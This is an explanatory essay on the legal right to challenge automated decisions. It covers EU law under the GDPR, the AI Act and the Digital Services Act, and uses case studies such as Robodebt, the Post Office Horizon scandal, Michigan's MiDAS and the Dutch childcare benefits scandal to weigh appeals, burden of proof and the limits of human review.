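Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when the person has explicitly consented, or when a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the company must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

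The word "solely" seems to let a company escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in the law. If the lender had made the decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no further explanation, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

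The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court relied on the fact that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. Anyone with a lender's records can check this by counting how many people with low scores got a loan. It is harder to check the assurance that Wisconsin's judges accepted in *Loomis*, where the trial judge said the score had made no difference.

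A second case settled how much the company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could follow it. Telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may help. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

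An explanation of this kind works well for challenging wrong data. A customer who learns that an extra €200 of monthly income would have changed the result may realise that the company recorded their income wrongly. The explanation is much less useful for challenging a bad formula, since the customer can't tell from one case whether the formula treats people like them too harshly.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person took part. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, including software that monitors exams for cheating, so a student flagged by a university's software could invoke this right. But Article 86 only entitles the student to an explanation, and they would need another rule to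 get the mark changed.

It is also unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The article formally applies from 2 August 2026, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the same amendment postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027. A company could argue that none of its systems counts as high-risk before then, and an applicant could reply that the annex already lists them. Until a court decides, applicants are safer relying on the GDPR.

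### Forty-five million complaints

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish how many of their decisions people contest and how many the platforms reverse. The GDPR doesn't require companies to do this for automated decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account has to give reasons and let the user complain free of charge, and it can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. People can also complain when a platform leaves up something they reported. If the complaint fails, they can go to court or to an independent dispute body, which the platform pays for but whose decisions it doesn't have to follow.

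In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions to the platforms and got 30 per cent reversed, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that the platforms reversed their decisions, at least in part, in 39.1 per cent of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 46 per cent at TikTok, just under 10 per cent at YouTube and 93.5 per cent at the shopping site SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't disclose the results.

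People who think a decision was wrong are more likely to appeal, so these percentages don't measure how often platforms make mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 50 of them wrongly. If 30 of the 50 wronged users complain, along with 45 of the other 950, and the platform decides every complaint correctly, it reverses 40 per cent of the complaints, although only 5 per cent of its removals were wrong. A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. YouTube's may be lower than TikTok's because YouTube makes fewer mistakes, attracts more hopeless complaints, or is less willing to admit that it was wrong.

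TikTok logged about 169 million moderation decisions in those six months, according to Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. Maynard's figures imply that it reversed about 7 million of them, or roughly 4 per cent, after users complained. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because many people don't bother to complain. But Trujillo and colleagues found that all eight platforms they studied reported inconsistent figures in different places, so this estimate could be far off.

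Users brought only 14,989 disputes to independent bodies in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. Of the disputes that reached a decision, 85.5 per cent went against the platform. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) points out that such cases are few and self-selected, though they show that platforms uphold some decisions they should have reversed.

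Many of the wins also came by default, without any review of the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, made about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) shows that in 72 per cent of them the platform never supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user. When it could examine the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59 per cent of the time. If the defaults count as wins, users won 88 per cent of cases, which suggests that default rulings also account for much of the 85.5 per cent across all the bodies. The problem was worst for suspended accounts, where the centre accepted more than 5,000 disputes but could review fewer than 150.

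A default ruling counts missing records against the party that holds them, which is a good rule if somebody can enforce it, but here nobody can. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, gives figures for User Rights, another dispute body, where some of them work. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, handled content as User Rights had recommended only about 13 per cent of the time, while TikTok did so almost 90 per cent of the time. Facebook and Instagram account for about four in five of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe accepts, so Meta's response matters more than any other company's.

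People who want something taken down may do worse still. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, tested five platforms for its report *Rights without reach* (2025). It says it reported 301 pieces of content that its lawyers considered criminal and made 134 internal complaints. Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, told the Commission in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) that the share of HateAid's complaints that succeeded fell from 24 per cent in 2024 to 7.2 per cent in 2025. The sample is small and HateAid chose it, but it is a useful check on an average that comes mostly from people who want their own posts or products restored.

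### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with the tax office's yearly figure. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the yearly figure evenly across the year.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses their job and earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights of the year. They claim benefits only while out of work, and correctly report an income of zero. The system divides their annual income of A$26,000 by 26, which gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 of income each time they claimed.

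The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Someone who really earned A$1,000 in a fortnight would lose A$450 of the benefit. The system therefore bills a person who owes nothing A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights without work, or A$5,850 in all.

Income averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year, but those people are less likely to need benefits. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it works especially badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. The law also required evidence about particular fortnights, which a yearly average can't supply, as *Crude,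 cruel and unlawful*, an article in the lawyers' magazine LSJ, explains.

The government claimed A$1.73 billion in false debts from about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to the summary of *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, so some people had to find payslips from jobs they had left years before. Some could not respond because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

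People could appeal to an independent tribunal, and those who did usually won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the tribunal wasn't satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, while in 114 it accepted averaging. People therefore won 79 per cent of these cases, but there was only about one case for every 800 people in the scheme. A judge's speech, the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, says the tribunal heard the cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. People who received later demands therefore had no way to learn that others had already defeated the same argument.

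The department knew that a tribunal had found the Robodebt scheme unlawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why. A minister in the next government says in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the government of the time could have appealed or changed its policy, but did neither. The official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted that she had never read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

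Public court cases finally led the government to stop relying on averaging alone. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, so the court no longer had a reason to rule. The case of Deanna Amato, who had learned of her supposed debt when the government took her tax refund, went further. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped the practice. It settled a class action the following year.

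### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From 1999 the British Post Office used Horizon, accounting software from Fujitsu, in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally demanded that the subpostmaster make up the difference. It prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including those charged by other prosecutors.

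Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought this rule impractical, and Parliament abolished it. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was some evidence that it hadn't. But the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied its Horizon accounting system, held most of the evidence of Horizon's faults, mainly error logs and records of remote changes to branch accounts. Before Seema Misra's trial in 2010, her defence asked for more of Horizon's data and didn't get everything it wanted, and the court sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

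The presumption is also flawed because software can be right almost every time and still be wrong about many of the shortfalls it reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12,000 branches each balance their accounts 300 times a year, and the software creates a false shortfall once in 100,000 times. It is right 99.999 per cent of the time, yet it produces 36 false shortfalls a year. If real thefts produce another 36, half of the people under suspicion are innocent. Courts saw only the cases with a shortfall, so the software's general reliability was weak evidence that a particular shortfall was real.

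In 2003 one subpostmaster, Julie Wolstenholme, obtained strong evidence against Horizon when Jason Coyne, an expert appointed for both sides in her dispute with the Post Office, criticised the system as defective. The Post Office settled confidentially and kept prosecuting other people. In 2019 a group of 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, persuaded the High Court that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Appeal judges began to overturn convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more at once in 2024.

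The presumption stayed in place after the convictions were quashed, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing it. A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including Paul Marshall and Peter Ladkin, has suggested a sensible compromise. Anyone who relies on disputed software would first disclose its known bugs, error logs and security records. They would not have to prove that the software was reliable unless this material raised real doubt about it. Shops would not have to prove in every shoplifting case that their tills work, and Misra's lawyers would have received much of what they needed.

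### Michigan and the Netherlands

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud. The system spread earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did, and sent people questions about any mismatch. Many of the messages went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If they didn't answer in time, the system could record a fraud finding by default, and the state could demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount. The state also seized wages and tax refunds. It later reviewed 40,195 automated fraud findings and concluded that 85 per cent were wrong. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

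In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax office wrongly treated more than 30,000 parents as fraudsters or made them repay far too much. A computer model selected some of them for checks, and for several years it counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials could reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid share of the childcare bill. Parents who asked for their files sometimes got pages almost completely blacked out. Until October 2019, most parents who appealed lost, because the highest administrative court accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

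### Why one person's win didn't help the next

| | Who had to prove what | Who held the records | Did it take effect before review? | What followed individual wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Recipients had to disprove the average | Former employers, banks and recipients themselves | Often, through deductions and seized tax refunds | The government continued averaging until late 2019 |
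| Horizon | Subpostmasters had to cast doubt on the software | The Post Office and Fujitsu | Repayments did; prison sentences followed a trial | The Post Office settled and kept prosecuting |
| MiDAS | Claimants had to answer an accusation of fraud | Employers and the state agency | Yes, if the claimant missed the deadline | Automated findings continued until people sued the agency |
| Dutch benefits | Parents had to account for every payment | Parents and the tax office | Yes, the tax office stopped benefits and reclaimed money | Few parents won until the highest court changed its mind |

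The burden of proof hurt people most when the other side also held the records. Robodebt's victims could often defeat a false debt if they reached the tribunal, because the government had no evidence beyond averaged income. Subpostmasters got a full trial, with lawyers and a jury, and still lost because they couldn't see what was wrong with Horizon. A right of appeal would have helped them only if they had also had a right to see the error logs.

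Taking the money first made people less likely to appeal. Someone who has lost a tax refund has less to spend on a lawyer, and the agency has no reason to hurry. Under Robodebt, the government could have waited to collect. Delaying collection of a A$2,000 debt by six months, at an interest rate of 5 per cent, loses a government about A$50, whereas taking that money from someone who doesn't owe it may leave them unable to pay the rent.

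None of the four operators responded to a lost case by checking similar ones, and conceding cost them little. The average Robodebt debt was about A$4,000, so losing 431 cases would have cost the government about A$1.7 million, or a thousandth of what it was claiming. An operator has little reason to repair its system if it can quietly settle the strongest cases against it and keep the rest of the money.

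The duty to repair should depend on what kind of mistake the challenger has found. If the agency confused one person with someone who has the same name, it need only correct that record. But if a tribunal finds that averaging can't prove a debt, every debt based only on averaging is suspect. The agency should then have to either appeal promptly or stop using the method and reopen the old cases. Australia's royal commission made recommendations along these lines, including that the tribunal publish its important welfare decisions. A new tribunal replaced the old one in 2024 and has a panel for cases that raise wider issues. But in March 2026 an Australian member of parliament was still calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decisions (Chaney, 2026, *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*).

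### Is human review enough?

Many rules, including the GDPR, treat human involvement as the main protection against a bad automated decision. MiDAS shows that this protection can fail. Besides the fully automated fraud findings, the state reviewed 22,589 in which a person had played some part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong too. The people may have handled different cases from the computer, so this figure doesn't measure exactly how much they helped.

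Experiments suggest one reason. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to about 45 per cent. All of them could see the scan and could have ignored the suggestion.

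Reviewers sometimes reject a computer's result. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who used a computer's risk score to screen calls about child abuse. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores. They had other information about the families and the authority to disagree. Australia's tribunal members also had authority and independence, and mostly rejected Robodebt's averages.

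"A human reviewed it" may refer to a clerk with two minutes per case and a target to meet, or to a tribunal that can demand evidence. As with auditors, a good way to test reviewers is to plant some mistakes and see how many they catch. This is better than counting how often they agree with the computer, because even careful reviewers should usually agree with a computer that is usually right. Institutions could also have reviewers write down their own view before they see the computer's decision, at least in a sample of cases. This takes longer, but without it reviewers may just copy that decision.

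### What appeals cost

Reviewing every complaint properly would be expensive. TikTok decided about 84,000 complaints a day from the EU alone in late 2025. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,000 people working seven-hour shifts every day. Many complaints also go to the wrong place. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights rejected as inadmissible 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received, about half of them because they fell outside the dispute rules.

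Some people abuse the complaints process, for example by repeatedly filing the same hopeless complaint to wear down a moderator. The Digital Services Act lets platforms suspend complainants for this, and Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in half a year, 92 per cent of them at YouTube. YouTube's share could reflect an unusual problem with abuse or a low tolerance for complaints. YouTube also reverses fewer decisions after complaints than almost any other large platform, and an outsider can't tell whether its users complain without good reason or its reviewers reject good complaints. A company that judges the complaints against it shouldn't also have the last word on who is abusing the process. An outside body could check a random sample of the suspensions.

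It isn't always right to suspend a decision until someone has reviewed it. Waiting to collect a debt costs the state a little interest, but leaving up a post that gives out someone's home address could get that person hurt. Whether to suspend a decision should depend on who the delay would harm. If it would harm a third party, the platform can act first and review quickly. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, which is too slow for a post about next week's election.

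Procedure can also accumulate until government barely works. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, describes an American regulator that took three years to change one number, the limit on fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 public comments in that time. A wrongly accused claimant asks for much less than a change to a national rule. Still, a welfare agency that held a full hearing over every small correction would have less time and money for the people it serves.

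Caputo argues that courts should defer to agencies that audit their AI systems to a proper standard, because one audit can cover many decisions. Auditing Robodebt would have taken far less work than hearing 433,000 appeals, since an auditor who compared a few hundred averages with real payslips would have found the fault. But an auditor checking the method wouldn't have noticed that the agency had recorded one person's employer twice, and that person would still have needed someone to appeal to.
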